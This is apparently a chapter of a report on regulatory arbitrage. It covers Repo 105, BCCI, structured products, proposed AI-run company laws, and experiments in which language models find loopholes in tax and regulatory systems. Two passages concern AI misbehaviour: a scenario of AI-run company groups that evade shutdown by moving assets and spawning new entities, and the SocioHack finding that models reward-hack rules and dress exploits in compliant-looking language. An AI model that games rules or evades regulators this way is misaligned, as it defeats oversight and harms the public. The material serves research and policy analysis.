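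Valukas did not decide whether the accounting complied with the standard, because the reports could be misleading either way. A conduit reduced a bank's capital requirement even when the regulator understood it, because the rule set the lower charge. Repo 105's lighter classification, however, was of little use without secrecy, since an investor who understood it would have added the $50 billion back to Lehman's balance sheet. Repo 105 was therefore a deliberately evasive structure, even if every entry in the accounts followed the rules.

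### Instruments that are hard to read

Lehman changed the label on a simple loan, but banks that sell to households can disclose every term and still leave buyers with a poor idea of what they are buying. In Europe, many sell *structured products*, investments whose return depends on a formula. An invented one-year product might pay 8% unless the worst of three shares falls by more than 40%, in which case the investor bears that share's loss. If the chance of such a fall is 20% and the average loss is then 45%, the expected return is 0.8 × 8% − 0.2 × 45%, or −2.6%. The advertisement can truthfully feature the 8%, called the *headline rate*.

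In *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, Célérier and Vallée (2017) studied 55,000 such products issued in Europe from 2002 to 2010, measuring each product's complexity through text analysis of its payoff formula. The invented product would score higher than a deposit because its formula includes a condition on three shares. Over the period, the gap between headline rates and ordinary interest rates widened, formulas became more complex and risky products became more common. Products with higher headline rates tended to be more complex and riskier. In an earlier version, *What Drives Financial Complexity?* (2013), they reported that these products also appeared more profitable for the banks that sold them. Célérier and Vallée (2015) found that these products later performed worse for investors, and that banks were more likely to issue them when interest rates were low. According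 to *Catering to investors through product complexity* (2016), another version of the same work, banks that targeted low-income households sold complex products more often.

Célérier and Vallée see complexity as a by-product of supplying savers who want a high rate, and do not conclude that banks add it to confuse people. A bank can't offer 8% when deposits pay 2% unless it takes something away in other circumstances, which the formula has to set out. This is a version of the demand-side view in which meeting demand can leave the customer worse off. It also means that complexity could spread without any intent to hide, because banks keep issuing whatever sells.

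The case that customers need these products looks weaker after Vokata's (2022) study of 28,000 that were designed to offer high yields. Expected and realised returns were both negative on average, and the price included average fees of 5% to 7% a year. Many of the products did worse in every possible outcome than options that investors could buy on an exchange, so a need for an unusual pattern of returns can't explain why someone would buy those. However, Faculti's *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* (2024) reports a later finding by Célérier that products with such formulas can encourage households to take investment risk. That could benefit cautious savers who would otherwise keep everything in a deposit account.

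Theorists disagree about whether competition removes bad products. In Carlin's model of retail finance, more competition led firms to make prices more complicated. Asriyan et al. (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, modelled product design instead, and found that less competition among designers, or higher demand, leads to more complex and lower-quality products. The rise in complex products when interest rates were low is consistent with the finding about demand, if low rates made savers keener on high headline rates.

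Professional investors also seem to misread complexity. In *Complexity in Structured Finance*, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019) examined mortgage-backed securities from the years before the crisis. Buyers could easily see the price of these securities, but not their quality. The paper measured complexity using the documents that issuers gave to investors. Securities from more complex deals defaulted more often and earned lower returns. Among securities with the top AAA rating, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity went with an 18% increase in default. Yet the yields were no higher, so buyers were not compensated for the extra risk. In a 2014 draft, Ghent and colleagues also found that rating agencies were more lenient towards complex deals.

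These results support Jin and colleagues' laboratory finding that readers under-react to complexity, and extend it to buyers with money and expertise. They are weaker evidence about the sellers. Issuers may have used complexity to hide bad loans, as the 2014 draft suggests, or they may themselves have misjudged the loans, and the yields would look the same either way. Reading the documents was enough to predict more defaults, so the results do not depend on hidden lemons that no computer could find.

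### Banks that left the opportunity alone

*Trust-preferred securities* gave American banks a cheap and lawful way to get round a costly rule. If regulation and taxes drive innovation, every bank should use such an opportunity. A bank set up a trust, which sold shares to investors and lent the proceeds to the bank. The bank could deduct its payments as interest on debt, while regulators counted the money as capital. *Why Do Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2014) reports that from 1996 to 2007 American banks as a group raised regulatory capital this way while buying back more ordinary shares than they issued.

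Almost every American bank could have issued these securities, but many did not. Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2015), in *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?*, explain this by assuming that each bank has a level of capital that suits its business. A bank that would choose to hold 5% therefore gains a lot from an instrument that helps it meet a requirement of 8%, while one that would choose 12% gains little. As predicted, the banks that issued the securities tended to be those that wanted more risk than the rules allowed. They also used other forms of regulatory arbitrage and did worse in the crisis. Boyson and colleagues found that neither the hope of a government rescue nor badly designed pay for managers was a main cause.

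This is important evidence against the idea that agents exploit every gap they find. The conduit data fit the same explanation, because banks with less equity used more liquidity guarantees. But overseers can take only limited comfort from this evidence, because the banks that do use such instruments are the ones it is most important for the rule to restrain.

### When an agent can draft the contract

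Liquidity guarantees and Repo 105 both exploited rules under which a small change to a contract sharply changed its legal treatment but barely changed its economics. Raising the collateral from $102 to $105 turned a loan into a sale, and the wording of a definition of default could cut a capital charge by 90% or more. An AI agent that can draft a contract in minutes could produce thousands of versions and check each against the rulebook for a similar effect. AI systems can already rediscover loopholes that lawmakers have since closed. An agent would also have a clear score to improve, such as a capital or leverage ratio. If Kane was right that banks adapt faster than their regulators, quicker drafting would widen the gap.

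The restraint that Boyson and colleagues found might not carry over to autonomous agents. A bank that chooses to hold 12% capital does so because its owners or managers dislike the risk of holding less. An agent scored only on the return on shareholders' money has no such preference, so it would always gain from getting round the capital requirement. A developer could restore the restraint by including the cost of risk in the score, but would have to measure that cost better than the capital rule does. No study has tested this, and real agents may have broader goals.

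The main obstacle, however, was getting other firms to take part, not drafting. No American law firm would give Lehman the legal opinion it needed, so it obtained one under English law and moved its American bonds through London. Lehman also had to find lenders. An employee was already pressing for more Repo 105 capacity with the Japanese bank Mizuho in November 2007, but Mizuho's limit doubled to $5 billion only on 28 February 2008, the day before the quarter ended. When Australia's central bank asked why Lehman wanted to do these trades, one employee warned a colleague that "the more people that know the truth, the more dodgy it can be". Conduits needed top credit ratings, willing money market funds and a bank that investors trusted to honour its guarantee, none of which an AI agent can produce by drafting faster.

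Retail products may be an exception, because the headline rate is enough to attract buyers, and a bank with existing branches and customers could use AI to design a different formula for each group of savers. In professional markets, much depends on the counterparty. Repo 105 lenders received extra collateral, so they had little reason of their own to refuse. If AI agents replaced the people who approve such trades and checked only whether the terms favoured their own firm, there might be nobody to ask the question that worried Lehman's employee.

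## Dividing activity between jurisdictions

Lehman went abroad only for a legal opinion on Repo 105. More often, a firm moves an activity to a country with a lighter rule. One overseer then loses authority over the activity, but another gains that authority and can see the whole activity. If the firm instead splits the activity between countries, each overseer may see only a part.

In a hypothetical example, one owner controls a bank in country A and another in country B. A customer owes the first bank $100 million at 10% interest and can't pay. The second bank lends $10 million to another of the customer's companies, which uses it to pay the first bank's interest. The auditor in A sees a loan that the customer is paying on time, and the auditor in B sees a new loan to a company that has never defaulted. If this continues for five years, and the second bank also lends the money to cover interest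 on its own loans, the total debt grows to $161 million. The banks will have reported $61 million of interest income, all of it paid with money the second bank lent. Anyone with both sets of books could find this quickly, but neither auditor has the right to see both.

### The Bank of Credit and Commerce International

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. By the end it had offices in about seventy countries and, according to *BCCI's Relationship with Foreign Governments* (Kerry and Brown, 1992), $23 billion in assets. That chapter is part of *The BCCI Affair*, the US Senate report in which John Kerry and Hank Brown set out the results of a four-year investigation.

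A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main licensed banks, and executives in London ran both.

| Part of the group | Registered in | Auditor until 1987 | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI Holdings | Luxembourg | Ernst & Whinney | None, because it was not itself a bank |
| BCCI S.A. | Luxembourg | Ernst & Whinney | Luxembourg, with the Bank of England watching the British branches |
| BCCI Overseas | Cayman Islands | Price Waterhouse | Cayman Islands |

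Luxembourg's supervisor was the natural candidate to oversee the whole BCCI group, but nearly all its business took place elsewhere. The Bank of England was closest to the people in charge, but treated BCCI as a foreign bank with branches in Britain. For more than a decade, neither of BCCI's two auditors objected to splitting the audit work, which Kerry and Brown count among the main ways BCCI hid its frauds in the early years.

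BCCI lent far more than was prudent to a shipping group that could not repay, and in the mid-1980s it lost hundreds of millions of dollars trading in financial markets. To hide the damage, managers moved money between the two banks and a third Cayman company so that bad loans appeared to earn interest, much as in the invented example. They also accepted some deposits without recording them.

BCCI used the same methods to enter the United States. It bought banks there through nominees, including the rulers of several Gulf emirates, who posed as the real buyers. Kerry and Brown conclude that without the nominees, regulators would have stopped BCCI from gaining an interest in any American bank. This meets the test for evasive structure because the nominees would have been useless if regulators had known whom they represented.

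Some of BCCI's complexity was incidental, because any bank operating in seventy countries needs local licences and subsidiaries. But Kerry and Brown found that Abedi had designed the "elaborate corporate spider-web" specifically to evade regulation. The best evidence for this is that staff treated the companies as interchangeable and that, according to Kerry and Brown, the liquidators found the group had in several respects run its affairs "as a single entity". A structure built for ordinary business reasons would usually affect how people did their work.

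Overseers were slow to put the parts together. In 1987 Price Waterhouse became the auditor of the whole group, and supervisors from several countries formed a committee to share information, but neither step exposed the fraud at once. In 1988 American prosecutors charged BCCI with laundering drug money. By early 1990 Price Waterhouse had found enough false or doubtful loans to alarm the Bank of England, but that April the two agreed to let the government of Abu Dhabi, a major shareholder, rescue the bank. The Independent (1992) reported that the Senate subcommittee blamed this deal for letting the fraud continue for another fifteen months.

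In March 1991 the Bank of England ordered a formal investigation of BCCI. Price Waterhouse drew on private files that Abedi's deputy, Swaleh Naqvi, had kept on the hidden dealings. Naqvi had faced the problem Sanchirico describes, that nobody could run such a scheme without a record of it. On 5 July 1991, authorities in several countries closed BCCI together.

According to Cornwell (1992), *'Network of international crime' exposed*, the closure cost a million depositors their money. Liquidators at first estimated that debts exceeded assets by more than $9 billion, though over the next two decades they recovered most of what creditors had lost. They could not work out which assets belonged to which bank, so the courts let them pool the assets of the two main banks. This is an example of *look-through*, which means treating a structure as the single activity it carries out, however it is legally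 divided.

BCCI is strong evidence that splitting a bank between jurisdictions can hide a very large fraud for years, but weaker evidence that better information would have stopped the fraud promptly. The banks stayed open for four years after Price Waterhouse gained access to both, and in the last of those years the Bank of England already had good reason to be suspicious.

### Where money goes when oversight differs

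*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) studied the simpler practice of moving business to a country with lighter rules. It compared bank lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007 with differences in how strictly each pair of countries regulated banks, as measured by surveys of national rules. Banks sent more money to countries with fewer restrictions than their own. The effect was significantly stronger where the receiving country was developed and had strong protection for property and creditors, since banks that lend abroad also want courts that will make borrowers repay.

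Even where two overseers apply the same rule, a firm may gain by changing overseers. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually at fixed intervals of a year or eighteen months. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same bank. Because the rotation followed a fixed schedule, differences in the ratings could not be explained by banks choosing lenient examiners. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Where state supervisors were more lenient, more banks failed. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state officials were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks, and attributed the gap partly to the greater weight state officials gave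 to the local economy.

The rotation limits the damage because a bank that misleads one examiner soon faces the other. BCCI's auditors did not rotate. The finding also means that countries can't remove the incentive to move just by adopting identical rules.

People who move money between tax havens often want secrecy more than lighter rules. A French resident who owes French tax on interest owes the same amount wherever the account is, so moving the account saves tax only if it stays hidden. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least twelve treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied the effect in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), using confidential data on who held deposits where. After a haven signed a treaty with a country,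 deposits held there by that country's residents fell by about 11% compared with deposits that no treaty covered. Most of the money moved to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country rather than returning home, so the least cooperative havens gained deposits.

Bilateral treaties covered few pairs of countries, which helps to explain this. Forty havens and 200 other countries, for example, would make 8,000 pairs, and 300 treaties would cover less than 4% of them. The treaties also provided information only on request, so a tax authority generally had to suspect someone before it could ask. That may be why most depositors stayed where they were. Some may also have put the same account in the name of a company in Panama, which would appear in the data as a Panamanian depositor.

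Anonymous shell companies were easy to buy. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 company-formation firms in over 180 countries. International standards require such firms to verify their customers' identities. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules or the penalties made little difference, but firms asked for documents less often when the customer offered to pay extra.

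At those rates, a buyer who wanted a company without showing any documents would need about five replies on average. An AI agent can send thousands of emails as easily as five, so whether any firms break the rules matters more than how many obey them. Findley and colleagues collected offers but did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A company also can't do much business without a bank account, which involves a separate check.

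### Companies run by AI agents

An *AI-run company* is a legal entity in which AI agents make the decisions, whoever owns it. In some places, the law may already allow an ordinary company to be run this way. The law professor LoPucki (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Entities* that software could lawfully have exclusive control of an American limited liability company (LLC) and of most kinds of company elsewhere. A founder could write an operating agreement that gives a program the power to make decisions, and then leave the company.

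LoPucki thought governments would be almost unable to prevent software from controlling companies, because they compete for the fees they earn by chartering them. A company can usually register in one place and trade in another, and courts where it trades generally apply the law of the place where it is registered to questions about who may run it. If one government bans control by software, companies can switch to another government's charter and go on trading as before. LoPucki also points out that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they have chartered, so they would not know which ones broke the ban.

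The experiment with company-forming firms supports the claim that governments often do not know who controls a company. But the bank-lending data suggest that competition between jurisdictions has a limit. An AI-run company that registers wherever the rules are weakest will still seek customers and contracts in countries with reliable courts, and those countries can regulate that trade even if they can't choose where the company registers.

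Charter competition matters most in Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses. The state earns more than $2 billion a year from corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). State officials have drafted a bill to create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have an AI agent as its legal manager. Supporters argue that an agent with a legal identity is easier to oversee. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that the AIC makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives people seeking damages an entity to claim against. Arbel and colleagues favour similar companies partly because each would tie the actions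 of a shifting collection of agents to a human owner.

Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the state would test AICs for thirty months. Each would have a single owner, enough capital for its business, and a name that includes "AIC" or the full phrase. It could do any lawful business except banking. The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action it takes, and state officials could inspect the owner's records of the test on request. Before doing business, the AIC would have to disclose its owner to the other party.

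The public would see much less than the officials. Anyone could read an AIC's certificate of formation, which names the company and its owner and describes its purpose. But the application to join the test and later reports to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) singles out this exemption as a problem for accountability. Officials could share the files with federal agencies and with foreign regulators who have authority over the business, but would not have to. A foreign regulator that had never heard of the company would not know to ask. BCCI's supervisors had a similar problem, because each held information that the others needed.

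The draft also bars one AIC from owning another, but an ordinary Delaware LLC may own an AIC, and the draft does not expressly ban an AIC from owning that LLC. An owner could therefore build a long chain by alternating the two kinds of company. During the test, a state committee would have to approve each application, so officials would probably notice a chain of any length. A permanent law without that approval would need a better rule against such chains.

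The owner's liability has caused the most controversy. Directors and officers usually answer for what a company does, and they can be personally liable for their own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this link to identifiable humans as the way the law stays enforceable. An AIC would have no human manager. Its owner would generally be protected from claims if the company had enough capital, unless the owner used it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or allowed business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. Drafter John Mark Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the bill is meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI might do.

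In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry's role. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. TechSpot also reports that Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker considered the liability shield too generous. As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

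A bill that President Javier Milei sent to Argentina's Senate in May would create companies that AI agents operate, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These companies could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders. The proposal appears bolder than Delaware's, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative. It also needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. On that point the Argentine bill is stricter than Delaware's.

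These proposals may have less effect on evasion than on liability. If LoPucki is right, software can already run an ordinary company without anyone disclosing it. An owner who wants to hide that has no reason to choose a form with "AIC" in its name, so the companies that register will tend to be those with less to hide. The owner's protection from liability might still attract some with more to hide.

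### A group that replaces its own members

In December 2026, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, described how a group of AI-run companies might survive attempts to shut it down. They imagine thousands of companies that register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or the European Union (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). The Marshall Islands already allow companies that members govern through software on a blockchain. If a regulator pursued one company, the group would immediately file court challenges, move any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and create new companies to hold them. *Human Indignity* (2018) described a simpler version, in which one company creates another to do something illegal and then cease to exist.

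Hoel and Aguirre argue that such a company will break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, which is Becker's formula for a risk-neutral offender. A human manager also has to consider prison. At least four American states have banned legal personhood for AI, but such bans would not help much, because each member of the group would be an ordinary company that uses software.

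Suppose the group has $50 million and divides it equally among a thousand companies. A fine on any one of them can collect at most $50,000. If each case costs the regulator $200,000, it loses at least $150,000 on every case, including those it wins. This holds even if the regulator has a complete list of the companies and knows that one system runs them all. The group's advantage therefore comes partly from putting its money out of reach, which doesn't require secrecy. Better monitoring alone would not remove that advantage, and the regulator would need the power to bring one case against the whole group.

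Courts have some of the tools for this. In the United States and much of Europe, creditors can recover assets that a debtor gave away to escape them, and a judge can freeze assets before a trial. A sudden transfer to a sister company for nothing in return is also good evidence that the two companies are connected. Each transfer made to protect the scheme therefore gives investigators a link between its parts, as Naqvi's files did in the case of BCCI. But software can move money in seconds, while a freezing order may take days, and money that has reached a country whose courts will not cooperate may never be recovered.

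*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that shutting down AI-run corporations poses no special problem, because states can dissolve the corporations they create. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, however, that power belongs to the Marshall Islands, while the harm occurs elsewhere. American or European authorities could only stop the company from trading with their own residents.

Delaware's draft would make part of the scenario harder to carry out within the state. An official could suspend a test and order the AIC dissolved at once. The owner could appeal to the state committee but no further, which would leave much less room for delay through the courts. Hoel and Aguirre also point out that corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended, and that evidence of an AI system's intentions might lie in millions or billions of documents. The draft would address this problem by presuming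 that an AI agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. But these rules would not bind a company that registered in the Marshall Islands.

Banks may be the most important point of control. A thousand companies need a thousand accounts, or a few shared ones that connect them. Banks have to ask who owns and controls a company, and many applications with similar documents would probably attract attention. A group could look for one careless or dishonest bank, just as people who want anonymous companies can look for one careless seller, and BCCI shows that a bank can be part of the scheme. But small foreign banks generally need accounts at larger ones to make payments in dollars or euros, so a regulator can put pressure on the larger banks. The group could use cryptocurrency to avoid these checks until it had to pay someone who wanted ordinary money.

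Suppliers provide another check. The companies need computing power and an AI model, and thousands of them might depend on a handful of providers. A provider that recognised the group could cut it all off at once, unless the group ran openly available models on its own machines. A business in physical goods is even easier to trace. The forty resin buyers would have to send their purchases to the same factory, and a delivery company would know the address. A group that sold only digital services would have no such deliveries to trace.

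Nobody has observed a group like this, and running one would require much more capability than trials have shown so far. Quinn reports that the AI agent Luna decides on stock and prices for one San Francisco shop. Coordinating lawsuits and accounts for thousands of companies would be much harder. The scenario is most plausible for a business that earns money online, keeps few assets in any one place and can quickly replace a company that loses its account.

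Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from accepting money to act as the responsible human. BCCI easily found nominees, even among heads of state. A rule like Argentina's, which requires a promoter with unlimited liability, would not deter a group that hired someone with nothing to lose.

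## What AI systems have done under rules and rewards

Researchers have placed AI systems in simulated tax codes and regulations and recorded what they did, but nobody has seen a group of AI-run companies hold off a regulator. Most of these experiments test whether a system rewarded for results finds gaps in the rules. A few also test whether it keeps exploiting a gap while someone tightens the rule. The argument about evasive structure also depends on systems adding companies, steps or intermediaries because an overseer then sees less, and there is much less evidence of this.

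### Finding gaps in tax law

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained simulated workers and a simulated government at the same time. The workers tried to keep as much income as they could for the effort they put in, and the government set tax rates to improve both productivity and equality. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), each run had ten tax periods, and the rates were lower on high incomes than on low ones. The workers learned to game these rates by alternating between periods of high and low income.

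An invented example shows how concentrating income in one period could reduce a worker's tax. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first $100 earned in a period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns $100 in each of two periods pays $80 in tax, while a worker who earns $200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays $60.

The simulated workers reduced the tax they owed, though nobody had told them to avoid it. They hid no income, because the government taxed exactly what they earned. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the comparison between tax policies depends on people having no responses beyond those in the simulation. Real taxpayers can also misreport their income or set up a company.

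In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of tax and company laws into code and used a search program to work out how a multinational that owned one patent should organise itself across the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda. The program could create subsidiaries and license or transfer the patent between them. A plan's score was the group's profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the structure.

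When Fratrič and colleagues ranked the complete plans, profits fell in sharp steps, even though every plan earned the same money from customers. In a tax system without gaps, profits would have been nearly equal. Plans in the top group used each of two provisions of Dutch tax law about 2.9 times, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. The program had rediscovered the core of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", an arrangement that companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax until about 2020.

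The experiment had no auditor, so extra structure could help only by lowering the tax due. Fratrič and colleagues proved that when several routes lead to the same final structure and the same profit, the shortest scores best, because every step costs money. They note that real tax avoiders add unnecessary steps as camouflage, which could not have improved their program's score.

The main obstacle to using such a program more widely was that language models could not translate law into code well enough. That obstacle is largely gone for tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn 26 tax forms and their instructions into a program, compare its results with sample returns line by line, and rewrite the parts that were wrong. With GPT-6, the resulting program completed all 51 test returns correctly, while the best model without such a program completed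 66% correctly. However, statutes leave much more open to interpretation than forms do, and loopholes often lie there.

Language models can also work directly from the legal text. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American tax-minimisation strategies, mostly from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. For each one, they gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

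One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. In a later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the same researchers called it a "wake-up call" but thought it would probably lose in court. They also thought it was likely a reportable transaction. Taxpayers have to disclose such transactions to the IRS, which makes them a poor way to escape oversight.

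Both models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The researchers had asked for tax strategies, so the experiment measured the models' ability to devise them rather than their inclination to do so. The models tested were also bad at recognising when a strategy would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, and the newer Claude 4 still rated 20 of them viable. An agent that made such errors would build many structures that fail their first audit.

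### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would find loopholes when told only to score well. AI researchers already knew that models in training often engage in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Liu and colleagues suspected that models could exploit laws and regulations in the same way, since these also set measurable targets and only partly state their purpose.

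SocioHack, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, including rules on share trading by company insiders, drug patents, airline tickets and the bankruptcy law behind the Texas two-step. The researchers removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes and used those amendments as an answer key. Another twenty systems are invented and have a planted loophole in a realistic setting. The last twenty move those loopholes to imaginary worlds, such as a magical academy, where a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

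At the start of each training round, the model reads the regulation, its role, the scoring rules and any patches, which are new rules that close loopholes it has already used. It then writes six plans in ordinary language. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decides which actions from a fixed list each plan involves, works out the consequences and awards points. The model in training never sees the list or how the actions on it lead to consequences.

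A plan gets no reward if it breaks a patch. Otherwise it gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among the round's six plans. Training then makes the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards. Gemini turns each successful exploit into a new patch before the next round. Ten rounds produce sixty plans for each rule system.

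On the real regulations, the trained model found loopholes that matched 61.25% of the historical amendments, and 90.85% of its strategies matched at least one amendment. Liu and colleagues compared these results with those of three methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model.

| Method | Real rules: amendments rediscovered | Real rules: precision | Planted loopholes found, realistic setting | Planted loopholes found, imaginary world |
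|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with patches | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Sixty plans at once, no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Training gave the best results on real rules, but by a smaller margin than the study's emphasis on reinforcement learning might suggest. The untrained model rediscovered more than half of the amendments just by writing sixty plans for a high score, and it did better than the trained model in the imaginary worlds. Training on the real rules did carry over, since the best model trained only on those rules beat models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 percentage points.

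The model had probably read about many of the real loopholes, which news reports and policy documents describe. In the drug-patent system, for example, its first discoveries matched reforms from 2003 and 2013 in the right order, and later ones matched restrictions that Congress has considered but not passed. Memory could explain much of this, but it can't easily explain the results in the imaginary worlds, where every method found at least half of the planted loopholes.

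Four other open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also rediscovered 46% to 52% of the historical amendments. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but they almost never refused when the task was to earn a high score. When asked to review its own strategies, the trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. A developer who relies on refusals or self-review would therefore miss most of the loopholes.

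The experiment depends heavily on Gemini, which scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged whether a strategy matched an amendment. Its judgements about matches agreed with human ones in 93 of 100 cases, and human annotators accepted its reading of which actions a plan involved about 90% of the time.

The trained model might still have learned Gemini's preferences instead of finding gaps in the rules. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This suggests that it had not learned Gemini's preferences but doesn't rule it out, since training can reinforce a habit without enabling the model to predict scores. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage. They tested no closed frontier models and no agents that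 act through tools.

### When the rules tighten

Under Becker's formula, higher penalties should deter a risk-neutral offender. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the real rule systems by factors from zero to twenty. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely lowered the share of amendments that the model rediscovered. One explanation is that penalties deter only plans that incur them, and a plan that follows the letter of the rule may not. The experiment changed the penalties but not the chance of detection, so it did not test whether heavier penalties lead to more hiding.

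Changes to the training process did little better. Without these changes, the model rediscovered an average of 70% of the amendments in three of the real systems, which covered insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. The most effective change made the model's plans less varied and cut this to 57%.

The patches provide the best evidence on whether a model keeps a gap open. Liu and colleagues extended training from ten rounds to a hundred in five of the real systems. The number of distinct loopholes kept growing, with totals ranging from 12 for basketball salary caps to 65 for airline tickets. Scores mostly peaked early and then declined, but some of the later, lower-scoring plans used the same underlying exploit while looking more compliant with the patches. Liu and colleagues attribute this to patches that addressed an exploit's visible form but not its mechanism.

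The same thing can happen with people. Suppose a call centre pays staff per completed call, and some hang up on customers to complete more. The manager then requires paid calls to last at least two minutes. If staff put customers on hold for two minutes before hanging up, they comply with the new rule, and the call records look better than before.

In SocioHack, the reward could produce this effect. A plan that Gemini recognises as breaking a patch gets no reward, but one that does much the same thing in acceptable language can still get one. Training will then favour the acceptable language, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. The patches also seem to have partly worked, because no plan passed in the final round in four of the five systems, and only 17% did in the fifth.

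One plan in the airline system included a precaution against the airline's detection methods, but this involved withholding information and added no structure to the plan. SocioHack does not measure structural complexity. Its measure of "depth" counts the separate patches needed to close a loophole, not the companies or steps the loophole uses, so a simple plan could have greater depth than an elaborate one.

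### Schemes that auditors cannot see

An older project, STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion and Law Through Heuristics), rewarded simulated tax schemes for avoiding attention. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, worked on it from 2012 to 2015 with funding from the research organisation MITRE. The project aimed to find signs of abuse in partnership transactions that serve the same economic purpose but can lead to very different tax bills.

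*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that evolves tax schemes and audit rules against each other. The program starts with 100 random sequences of transactions among two taxpayers and three partnerships, and 100 audit score sheets. Each sheet assigns points to events that an auditor might find suspicious. The points on a sheet add up to one, so giving more weight to one kind of event means giving less to others.

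The program rates each scheme by its fitness:

fitness = deductible loss × (1 − audit score)

The deductible loss is the loss a scheme creates for tax purposes, and the audit score stands for the chance of an audit. A scheme with a loss of 100 and an audit score of 0.9 has a fitness of 10, while one with a loss of 60 and a score of 0.1 has a fitness of 54. The less visible scheme wins although it saves less tax. A score sheet's fitness is the negative of the scheme's fitness.

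The program chooses which schemes to copy by repeatedly drawing two at random and keeping the fitter one. It then alters and recombines the survivors. Without those changes, a scheme that beats all the others would spread from one copy in 100 to about 92 in roughly eight generations. This process doesn't require the schemes or the program to have any intention to hide.

Hemberg and colleagues then varied what the auditor could see, using a known abusive scheme that makes a taxable gain disappear on paper. When the score sheets omitted the item that would have revealed it, the scheme emerged in 34% of runs within 100 generations and spread quickly once it appeared. More obvious schemes were usually more common early on, and the hidden one took over only after the auditors had adapted to those. When the score sheets could detect the hidden scheme, no scheme did well.

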